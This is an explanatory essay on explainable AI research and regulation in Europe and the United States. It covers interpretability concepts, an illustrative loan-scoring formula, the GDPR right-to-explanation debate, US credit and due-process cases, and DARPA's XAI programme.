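# Explainable AI in Europe and the United States since the mid-2010s: research, unresolved problems and regulation

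## What it means to explain an AI system's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers the methods and research that aim to make an AI system's behaviour or outputs understandable to people, including those who build it, use it at work, supervise it or are affected by it. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which derive their rules for turning inputs into outputs from past examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. Lenders use such models to score credit applicants, and hospitals can use them to estimate a patient's risk. Since the mid-2010s, XAI has been a subject of both research and law in Europe and the United States.

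Writers on the subject have never agreed on its vocabulary. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found a formal definition of the goal in only 11% of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. That figure is approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks. Some engineers use "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of a whole model and "explainability" for the explanation of a single decision given to a user. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible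 and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, treat the two words as synonyms.

### Why an accurate model can be opaque

A machine learning model is trained by adjusting its parameters, which are numbers that start out arbitrary. A training program compares the model's outputs with the known answers in a large set of past cases, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats the process many times. Nothing in this process selects for parameters that correspond to reasons a person would recognise. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations, each using the results of the layer before. Millions of parameters may contribute to a single output, so an engineer who can inspect all of them may still not know why a particular applicant scored so low.

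Accuracy is easy to measure because, as Lipton points out, the usual tests need only the model's predictions and the right answers. A developer can show that a model is right nine times in ten without knowing why. Lipton retells a case from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia gave lower estimates to those with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, those patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. The low estimates would have been correct in a test on records from the same period, but a doctor who could read the model's rule would have had a chance to object.

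AI systems other than neural networks can also be hard to understand. The "expert systems" of the 1970s consisted of rules that people had written by hand. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, these rules became too complex for users to follow, which led computer scientists to study explanation even then. Lipton argues that a weighted sum with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, although both techniques look simple.

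### Complexity and secrecy

A model is usually called a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any person to comprehend and to functions that their owners keep secret. Pedreschi (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, makes the same distinction and includes credit risk among his examples. The distinction matters because publishing a simple secret formula makes it clear, but publishing a complicated model leaves it opaque.

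COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again, is both complicated and partly secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, count 137 variables behind it, enough for typing errors to go unnoticed. Yet its official documentation describes the last step of the calculation as simple arithmetic. The score for the risk of violent crime is a weighted sum of five quantities, but the documentation shows the weights only as the letter "w", without their values.

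The three researchers tried to check that description from outside, using data from Broward County in Florida. If the score fell in a straight line with age, the lowest raw score at each age should do the same, but it followed a curve. By their estimate, the general score dropped by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33 and by 0.021 a year after 50. Their method assumes that, at most ages, the data include somebody with the lowest-risk value on every other input, which they could verify only in part. Only the company that owns COMPAS could settle the question.

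*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts a court case involving this kind of secrecy. A Wisconsin court relied on a COMPAS score when sentencing a defendant named Loomis. The state's Supreme Court held that this did not violate his rights, because he knew which factors the score took into account. He could not examine how much each factor had counted, since the company guards that as a trade secret. A list of factors does not explain how they combine to produce a score, as a smaller example shows.

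### A loan decision

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant with the following rule, the loan model for short:

score = 80 − 10D − 6L − 12S − 8DL

D stands for high debt, L for a late payment and S for short employment. Each equals 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not. DL is D multiplied by L, so it equals 1 only when both apply. The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant has high debt, a late payment and short employment. Her score is 80 − 10 − 6 − 12 − 8 = 44, so the lender refuses her. A reference applicant, who has none of the three, scores 80.

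The rule is far smaller than anything a real lender would use, but its form is realistic. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has trained credit models with logistic regression, which is built on a weighted sum, and Lipton notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs included debt ratios and numbers of late payments.

The formula's last term makes it hard to say how much the late payment lowered the refused applicant's score. High debt alone lowers the score by 10 points and a late payment alone lowers it by 6, but the two together lower it by 24, not 16. The extra 8 points come from the combination. The late payment therefore accounts for 6 points if it is added to a record with neither mark, and 14 if it is added to a record that already shows high debt. Both answers follow from the formula, and nothing in it makes one of them the right answer, so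 "the reason" for a refusal can be ambiguous even when every number is visible.

### Kinds of explanation

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly, as when a loan officer works out the score of 44 with a pencil. Lipton calls the strict version of this property simulatability, meaning that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the parameters in a reasonable time. Rudin holds that no single definition of simplicity can cover every field, though for tabular data a small number of inputs often helps, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

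A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. If the lender replaced its formula with a large neural network, it could run a second program that varied the applicant's details, recorded how the score changed, and reported which details affected it most. The advantage is that the lender can keep the neural network. For some systems there is little alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but observe that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots).

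Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, as when the lender tells the applicant how she came to score 44. A *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole, as when the lender publishes the formula. A post hoc explanation can be global, as a simplified copy of an entire neural network is, although Beaudouin and colleagues use "post hoc" as another name for "local". According to a list by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which Beaudouin and colleagues cite, a useful local explanation might identify the main factors in a decision, show whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome, or explain why two similar cases ended differently. A feature attribution addresses the main factors by giving each input a number for its contribution to one output. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for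 the output to change.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be wrong without people noticing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that much of the literature had conflated. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. If the lender tells the refused applicant that high debt and a late payment together cost her 24 points and short employment cost 12, the explanation is faithful. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. If the lender tells her that her income was too low, she may well believe it, even though the formula does not use income.

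Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge to rely on. Users' success with a system also can't show whether its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would take sensible-looking highlights as a sign that the answer is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

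An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misstate the reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model built to explain the first could use race and reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would then give "because they are black" as the reason for a score that did not use race. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful post hoc explanation would be identical to the original model and make it redundant, while any less faithful explanation is wrong in some cases. If one explanation in ten is wrong, a user who cannot tell which one has little reason to trust the other nine.

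Jacovi and Goldberg accept that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. They propose that researchers instead measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and inputs, and decide when that is enough. They include interpretable models, since the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Their proposal looks more practical, provided that faithfulness can be measured. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

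### Four audiences and their questions

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also specify to whom. They distinguish six roles, including the people whose records were used to train the model, and use a loan application as one of their scenarios. Four audiences are enough for most purposes.

The developer needs to know whether the model works for sound reasons and where it will fail, which requires detail about the whole model and the data behind it. The person who uses the system to make a decision has a narrower question, which is whether to follow the output in a particular case. A loan officer who sees a score of 44 may know that the late payment was the bank's own mistake, and needs to see quickly whether it affected the score. Beaudouin and colleagues give a similar example from driving.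 An engineer who investigates why a semi-autonomous car failed to slow down for a cyclist needs a full technical record, while the driver needs to know only that the car has not detected the cyclist.

The affected person, here the applicant, asks why she was refused, whether she can challenge the refusal, and what she could do differently next time. A regulator asks whether the system complies with the law across many decisions. Tomsett and colleagues add that an investigator may need to test hypothetical cases on the system as it was when it produced the disputed output, which is expensive if the owner updates the model continually.

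One explanation rarely serves all four. Suppose the lender publishes the full loan model. The developer still does not know whether people with both high debt and a late payment default often enough to justify the extra 8 points. The loan officer still does not know whether the record of the late payment is correct. The applicant can see what counted against her but has to work out which change would bring her to 60. The regulator cannot tell from the formula alone whether the lender refuses one group of people far more often than another. An explanation that answered all these questions would be long, and most of it would be useless to any one reader.

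The audiences' interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system will game it. Lipton shows how this happens with credit ratings. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and keeping her spending the same, even though this doesn't make her more able to repay. Lenders therefore sometimes have a better reason to withhold explanations than protecting trade secrets, though they can easily cite one reason when their real motive is the other.

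### Why interest grew around 2015

Computer scientists had studied explanation for some forty years before it became a prominent subject. In the 2010s, large datasets and cheap computing power made deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, accurate enough for wide use. Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of research on explanation to 2016 and give three causes: deep-learning researchers needed tools to explain their networks' results, companies wanted AI in safety-critical products, and the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data. Also in 2016, Lipton described politicians, journalists and researchers who wanted to know whether automatic decisions met ethical standards. Software was already approving credit, filtering job applicants and scoring defendants. In the United States, DARPA, the military's research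 agency, later funded a programme on explainable AI.

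## First legal demands for explanation, 2015 to 2018

Long before the GDPR, credit laws in the United States and personal data laws in Europe required explanations of some decisions. Both sets of laws were in force in 2015, but neither was written with machine learning in mind.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. A 1976 amendment extended the ban to other grounds, including race and age, and gave rejected applicants the right to a statement of specific reasons. The Senate committee that handled the amendment thought lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that applicants would learn what to correct. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a completed application to send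 an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them.

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender breaks the rule if it says only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulators' official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the scoring system used, and a lender may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find it odd. The regulators also advise that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

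Lenders may choose how to pick the principal reasons, and the commentary gives two methods as examples. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers in the loan model. The only people who score just above 60 have a late payment and short employment but no high debt, which gives them 62. The refused applicant differs from them only in her debt, so under the first method high debt is the principal reason and short employment is not a reason. But if most of the lender's applicants have clean records, her points for employment are nearly 12 below the average for all applicants, so short employment is also a principal reason under the second method.

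The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the data behind a credit decision. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit bureau's report must name the bureau, and the applicant can then get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. Since July 2011 the lender has also had to disclose any credit score it relied on and the key factors that lowered it. Neither Act distinguishes between a refusal by a loan officer and one by a computer, so a lender that replaces a simple formula with a neural network must still give the applicant its reasons. US regulators later issued guidance on how this duty applies to AI lending.

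### The "logic involved" in Europe

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right to see the data that organisations in almost every sector held about them. Article 12(a) added a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing, at least where a computer alone made a significant decision. A directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law, so this right varied from country to country.

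In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi compared national laws and rulings on explaining automated decisions. French organisations had to disclose the general logic and the types of data they used, but not the full weights. British law exempted trade secrets from disclosure. German law went further, with a separate right to the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision. In 2014, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a credit bureau, could keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights and comparison groups. The court also found no automated decision in the case, because SCHUFA's score only prepared a decision that a human made. An Austrian authority thought that required disclosure could include weights, subject to trade secrets in each case.

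Under the German court's interpretation, the refused applicant could have learned which factors the lender considered (her debt, late payment and employment), but not the numbers 10, 6, 12 and 8, which are needed to check her score of 44. Few courts ever examined the right, and after twenty years "logic involved" still had no settled meaning.

### What the GDPR contains

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The maximum fine for serious breaches is 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

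Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations: a contract with the person makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, even then. The provisions that bear on explanation are these:

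| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When an organisation collects data from the person | Notice that automated decision-making exists, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences | Yes |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the data come from someone else, normally within a month | The same | Yes |
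| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks, before or after a decision | The same | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | When an automated decision rests on a contract or explicit consent | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | As a comment on Article 22 | The safeguards of Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" | No |

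A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators set out their purposes before the articles begin. Recital 71 is the only place in the GDPR that mentions an explanation of a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest court on EU law, held in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. Recital 71 also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, so the loan applicant's case falls under Article 22 if no human took part.

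### The dispute over a right to explanation

The argument over a right to explanation began with a short workshop paper for computer scientists. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) claimed that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could tell which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

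Their reasons concerned discrimination as well as legal wording. They simulated a lender whose applicants, white and non-white, all had a 95% chance of repaying. They trained a model on 500 invented records and had the lender approve a loan only if it was confident that the applicant's chance of repaying exceeded 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused all of them because it had too few records to be confident about their group. A refused applicant could not have found this cause in any variable in the data.

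Goodman and Flaxman's legal argument was thin. Selbst and Powles traced how it changed between versions of the paper in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). Goodman and Flaxman first relied on recital 71, which is not binding. They later relied instead on Articles 13 and 14, which apply when an organisation obtains someone's data, usually before it has made any decision about that person. They did not discuss Article 15, which contains the same words and which a person can invoke after a refusal.

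Wachter and colleagues answered by classifying explanations as global or local, and as given before or after a decision. Only a global explanation is possible before the decision. They defined a "right to explanation" as a right to learn the reasons for a decision after it has been made, and looked for such a right in the three places where it might be found.

Wachter and colleagues found no right to explanation in Article 22(3), which lists safeguards without mentioning one. They inferred from the drafting history that the omission was deliberate. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in the article itself, but the member states' governments preferred to put it in a recital, where it ended up. Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 could not require an explanation of a specific decision because the information is due before the decision is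 made. People can request information under Article 15 after a decision, but the article uses the same wording as the other two, and they read its phrase "envisaged consequences" as referring to future effects. They concluded that the GDPR grants only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

Their case against recital 71 is strong, and the recital's wording supports Goodman and Flaxman less than it first appears to. It refers to a decision reached after "such assessment", which Goodman and Flaxman took to mean an algorithmic assessment. In the Parliament's draft, the same phrase followed a right to "human assessment". If the phrase means human assessment, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation of what the loan officer decided on review, but might never have to explain the original score of 44.

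The argument about Article 15 is weaker. Wachter and colleagues conceded that grammar alone could not settle the article's meaning, and relied on how national courts had treated the earlier directive. They also accepted that judges might later find a right to explanation in Article 15 or Article 22(3), since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing how it was made. The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in rulings in 2023 and 2025.

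### What counts as meaningful

Selbst and Powles thought both papers had neglected the most important words, "meaningful information". The GDPR requires such information about "the logic involved", whereas the directive had required "knowledge" of it. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is usually not a technical expert, and must at least enable her to use her other rights. For example, someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to understand it well enough to tell whether she may have a discrimination claim. The French and Dutch versions of the GDPR support this kind of practical test, because both use a word for "useful".

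On this view, separating the system from the decision makes little sense. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Anyone with the complete loan model and the applicant's record can work out, before the lender announces its decision, that she will score 44. Selbst and Powles also rejected the name "right to be informed", since information about how a system works is itself an explanation. They feared that a company's lawyers would quote the earlier paper's title in court to avoid giving an explanation.

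Selbst and Powles are right about determinism, but the point supports their case less than they suggest. It holds for a complete explanation, which they agreed the GDPR does not require. A lender could accurately tell an applicant that its system considers debt, late payments and employment, and she would still be unable to work out her score. They would reply that such a list is not meaningful. Their case therefore depends on the word "meaningful", and the text favours their reading, because the legislators added that word to the old formula and Wachter and colleagues gave it no separate meaning.

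Selbst and Powles also fairly complained that Wachter and colleagues treated recitals inconsistently, dismissing recital 71 as non-binding but citing others to show that trade secrets could limit what a company must disclose. They answered the argument from drafting history by saying that negotiators reject many proposals for many reasons, and may have thought that Articles 12 to 15 already covered explanation.

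The word "solely" in Article 22 is a more serious obstacle for someone seeking an explanation. Wachter and colleagues warned that if any human involvement takes a decision outside the article, a lender could avoid the duties by having an employee click "confirm". The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's data protection regulators, rejected that reading in draft guidelines of October 2017. Selbst and Powles report that the regulators wanted oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The draft supported both sides of the debate about explanation. The regulators described Article 15 as a general form of oversight rather than a right to have a particular decision explained, but they also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how the organisation reached it.

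### Whether a right to explanation would help

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubted that a right to explanation, if it existed, would do much good. They checked the GDPR against well-known complaints about algorithms and found that it often would not apply. Risk scores used in American courts, for instance, are at least nominally advice to a judge, so the decision is not solely automated.

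Another of their examples is a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard. She searched for 2,184 names associated with racial groups, and on one website names associated with black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. It is doubtful whether showing someone an advertisement is a "decision" about her, or a significant one. Article 22(4) has special rules for sensitive data, so Sweeney might have had a better claim if Google's system had used race, but she could not have found out whether it had without the explanation she was trying to obtain.

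Edwards and Veale also questioned whether people want explanations. Mario Costeja González, whose case against Google established the European "right to be forgotten" in 2014, wanted Google to remove a link to an old report of his debts and showed no interest in why it ranked so high. Edwards and Veale worried about a "transparency fallacy", in which companies give people information they can do little with and nothing else changes.

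None of this shows that the right does not exist, and Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation may well help to overturn a refusal of credit. But an explanation may not be enough. Suppose the late payment on the applicant's record was the bank's mistake. An explanation would reveal the error, but correcting it would raise her score only from 44 to 58, which is still too low for approval. She would also need to know what else to change. To address this need, Wachter and Mittelstadt, now with Chris Russell, proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that people be told what would have produced a different result.

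Edwards and Veale put more hope in parts of the GDPR that do not depend on individual complaints, such as the duty to assess the risks of some data processing in advance. They wanted regulators and civil society groups to examine whole systems for accuracy and bias. The Working Party's guidelines recommended similar checks, under the name "algorithmic auditing". *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) classes such auditing as work for designers, programmers and certifiers, unlike the Article 15 right of access, which belongs to individuals.

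### Administrative decisions in France

While scholars argued over the GDPR, France passed a more explicit rule for its own administration. Under the Digital Republic Act of October 2016, a public body that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also provide the algorithm's rules and the main features of its use. Larger public bodies must publish the rules of their main decision-making algorithms online.

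A decree of March 2017 requires the public body to explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and what operations it carried out. The body must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the situation of the person concerned. Legally protected secrets are exempt. If the lender in the example were a French public body, the applicant could ask for the numbers behind her 44 points, which German law had let SCHUFA withhold.

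The French rule covers decisions based even partly on an algorithm, so the duty to explain applies even when a human signs the decision. It does not apply to private banks. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council added a limit on machine learning. It held that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation, because officials must be able to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm treated her case.

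### Two American cases on secret scores

The United States had no comparable statute for public algorithms, so people challenged them under the constitutional right to due process, which requires government to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence in *State v. Loomis*, the COMPAS case. The judges reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence.

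The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict how courts may use such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or make it the determining factor in a sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the company has kept its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. With this warning, a judge knows to be careful but still has no way to find out whether a particular score is wrong. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

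Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district used a private company's statistical system to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company treated its software as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017 a federal trial court rejected several of the teachers' claims, including the argument that the system was too irrational to be lawful. But it allowed their claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores and could lose their jobs through an undetected error.

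The court did not order the company to reveal its method. The judge wrote that if a public employer cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the algorithm secret. The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. There was therefore no final judgment, and other courts did not have to follow the ruling. The main difference between the two cases is that the Wisconsin judges thought it was enough for a person to be able to check the inputs, while the Houston judge thought the teachers needed to be able to verify the result.

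### Sectors and reasons, data and automation

By 2018, the American duties depended on who made the decision and what it was about. Lenders had to give reasons, and public employers, as part of the government, had to follow fair procedures. The European duties depended on whether an organisation processed personal data and whether a machine made the decision alone. Wisconsin's judges tolerated COMPAS partly because a person made the final decision, whereas under the GDPR, which does not cover criminal courts, a person's involvement can remove the right to information about the logic behind the decision.

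In the United States, the hypothetical loan applicant could obtain the principal reasons for her refusal, even if a loan officer had made the decision, but she had no right to the weights. In the EU, if the refusal was fully automated, she could ask for meaningful information about the logic and insist that a person review her case. She would have had the same EU rights if a computer program had rejected her for a job. An American job applicant rejected by the same program had no general federal right to be told why.

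## Public research programmes, 2015 to 2021

The credit and data protection laws required explanations but did not specify how a lender could obtain one from a neural network. Governments in the United States and Europe funded research on this problem. In the United States, DARPA planned one large programme in 2015 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. European funders supported many smaller projects, most of which began in 2019 or 2020.

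### What DARPA wanted

DARPA designed its Explainable AI programme for end users who depend on an AI system's output and have to decide what to do with it. Gunning and Aha (2019) give two examples in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. An intelligence analyst needs to know why a system recommended certain activity for further investigation. Someone who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route needs to understand how the vehicle makes decisions in order to use it properly on later missions.

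This aim went further than an adverse action notice, which covers only a decision the lender has already made. DARPA also wanted users to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses and predict its behaviour in new situations. In lending, this would mean that a loan officer who had seen enough explanations could predict how the model would treat the next applicant.

### The assumed trade-off

DARPA assumed that the most accurate kinds of model are usually the hardest to explain. Gunning (2016) presented the plans to potential bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, using a graph with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. He marked the explainability scale as "notional", so the graph illustrated the assumption and did not report measurements.

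DARPA did not try to find one best compromise. It wanted to give developers a range of methods that were easier to explain than existing ones and nearly as accurate, and it funded three strategies for producing them:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that its internal features correspond to things people recognise, or trains a second network to generate explanations.
- *Interpretable models* are new techniques for learning rules, causal relationships or other structures that a person can follow.
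- *Model induction* treats any existing model as a black box, experiments with its inputs and infers a simpler approximate model from the outputs. It is a form of post hoc explanation.

A lender with an opaque neural network could use model induction by submitting thousands of invented applications to the network and fitting a decision tree to its outputs. With the second strategy, the lender would replace the network.

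Rudin disputed the assumption for data such as loan records, arguing that interpretable models are often just as accurate. The assumption was more reasonable for DARPA's test problems, which mostly involved images, video and simulated missions, because researchers did not expect a formula as short as the loan model to recognise objects in images.

### Teams and test problems

Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year, and DARPA chose 11. If those estimates held for the full four years, the teams cost between $35 million and $88 million in total. Each team was supposed to include specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction, because DARPA wanted both an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations.

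The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a system classified events in large collections of video, text and other material, and an analyst had to separate real finds from false alarms. In autonomy, a system learned by trial and error to carry out simulated missions, for example with a drone, and an operator had to decide which future tasks to give it. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

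The research teams' methods varied widely. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons in an image-recognition network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could list two wheels and handlebars as its reasons for the label "bicycle". Charles River Analytics tested a pedestrian detector by systematically adding and removing concepts that people would recognise, then built a causal model from the changes in its output. The Palo Alto Research Center built an interface that divided a simulated drone's flight path into segments and explained each one.

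### The psychology of explanation

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA funded psychologists partly because of the limits of early AI systems. These systems could print every step of their reasoning, but, as Gunning and Aha note, a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users the understanding they needed.

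The team first reviewed a very large literature to find out what makes an explanation good (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*). It then proposed a sequence of effects that researchers could test one by one. A good explanation improves the user's *mental model*, her picture of how the system works. With a better mental model, she performs her task better and learns when to rely on the system and when to doubt it. The sequence can fail at any stage. A user may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand the system better but still make the same decisions.

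In 2016 DARPA's Gunning wanted the psychologists to turn their theory into software that would predict how good and effective an explanation was, and to check its predictions against the other teams' results. In the schedule they published in 2019, Gunning and Aha mention only a "theoretical model". Theories of explanation were probably not precise enough to program.

### How the teams tested explanations

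DARPA accepted that software could not measure the quality of an explanation, so the teams had to run experiments with people. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, gave them a template with four conditions. Participants used the new system with no explanations, with partial explanations or with an explanation of every output, while a control group used a leading conventional system that did not explain its outputs.

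The template separates two effects. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations contribute. Comparing the new system without explanations to the control shows whether the developers gave up any performance to make their model explainable.

Researchers measured users' satisfaction, mental models, performance and trust separately, and also assessed the explanations against set criteria. The loan model shows why measuring satisfaction alone is not enough. Suppose a loan officer has read that a late payment lowers the score by 6 points, and has to predict the applicant's score once the bank deletes the mistaken late payment. She will say 50, but the correct score is 58, because the explanation left out the extra 8 points deducted when a late payment is combined with high debt. Her wrong prediction shows that she misunderstood the model, even though she may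 have found the explanation perfectly clear.

The plan for choosing test problems became looser over time. In 2016 Gunning intended the teams to choose their own problems at first and then compete on a common set designed by the evaluator. By 2019, according to Gunning and Aha, the teams also had a say in choosing the problems for the second phase. If two teams tested different explanations on different tasks, no one could tell from their results which explanation was better.

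### What the experiments found

In total, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to DARPA's summary slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021). About 10,800 of them did an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, although this is little evidence that the explanations helped. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting them took effort, which could make performance worse. These conclusions are plausible and come from many participants, but Turek gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much anyone gained. Later experiments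 examined the same questions in more detail.

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, developed Guided Zoom, a technique for telling apart very similar things, such as variants of an aircraft, and tested it without human users. After an image classifier makes a prediction, an algorithm originally written to produce explanations finds the parts of the image that led to it. The algorithm then compares those parts with the evidence the classifier relied on for that class in training. If the two do not match, the technique can change the prediction.

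| Images | Accuracy of the ordinary classifier | Accuracy with Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are modest, though the model made about 15% fewer errors in classifying birds. Work on explanation can therefore make a model more accurate, but this does not refute DARPA's assumed trade-off, because the underlying classifier was as opaque as before.

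Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a system for detecting collapsed lungs in chest images. To explain a diagnosis, the system showed radiologists examples from its training data. A program had selected these examples to teach the radiologists as efficiently as possible how the system classified images. Turek reports that the radiologists were then better at predicting the system's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition. By DARPA's criteria this was a success, because they had learned how the system behaved. The result does not show that they made better diagnoses, which would also have required them to notice and overrule the system's errors.

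Oregon State University's team compared four combinations of explanations for an AI agent. Some explanations highlighted what had influenced the agent's choice, and others showed the rewards it expected. Several combinations had strengths, but none was best overall. The team suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent mental model of the agent because it had no coherent model of its own, and then built an agent that did. If so, a better interface cannot fully make up for how developers built the agent.

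In another Berkeley experiment, people could give written advice to a self-driving system. According to Turek, advice made the car safer and increased trust significantly more than the system's explanations alone. For someone responsible for a system, being able to correct it may matter more than getting another explanation of its errors.

### What remained afterwards

DARPA promised on its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page that the programme's final product would be a library of software modules that others could develop for military or commercial use. The psychologists' literature review and measures were also useful outside the programme, because neither depended on any one team's technology.

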